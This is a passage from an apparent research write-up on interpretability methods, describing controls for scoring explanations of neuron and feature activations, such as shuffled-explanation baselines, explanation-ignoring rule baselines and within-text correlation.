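The simplest control is to repeat the scoring with each unit's explanation swapped for another unit's. If the scores depend on the explanations, correlation should fall to about 0, and balanced accuracy and AUROC to about 0.5. In Jev's detection scores, balanced accuracy fell from 0.803 to 0.504 and AUROC from 0.893 to 0.499. Paulo and colleagues used shuffled explanations as a baseline for intervention scores. *CoSy* (2024), a framework for evaluating neuron explanations, compared the true labels of 50 output neurons with randomly chosen ones.

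This control is easy to pass. The explanation "the word stop" would easily beat a random one, even for a feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't". Swapping explanations between units that fire on similar text would be a harder test. Shuffling can also exaggerate how much the explanation contributes, because a wrong explanation may lower the score more than having none. Chen's trained encoder kept 31% of its score with shuffled explanations, while the version trained without explanations reached 83%.

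The second control is the best score that any rule can get on the same items while ignoring the explanation. It shows how high a score the sample's construction alone allows, and it matters most for scorers trained on similar data. Chen treats a score as evidence about an explanation only if it beats every such rule and shuffling the explanations removes the advantage. This standard is safe, but stricter than necessary for scorers without access to the cue a rule uses. Jev fails it on OpenAI's neurons, even though shuffling the explanations removes nearly all of its score. Evaluators should also choose the rules in advance, because the best of many rules will score well partly by luck.

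For simulation, the within-text correlation r_w adds a third check. It gives no credit to the first-five rule or to the oracle given each text's mean, since neither distinguishes tokens within a text. But it still rewards the centre rule when crops are centred. In the idealised set of 25 windows, that rule's within-text correlation is 0.894, slightly higher than its pooled correlation of 0.889, so r_w needs windows cut at random offsets.
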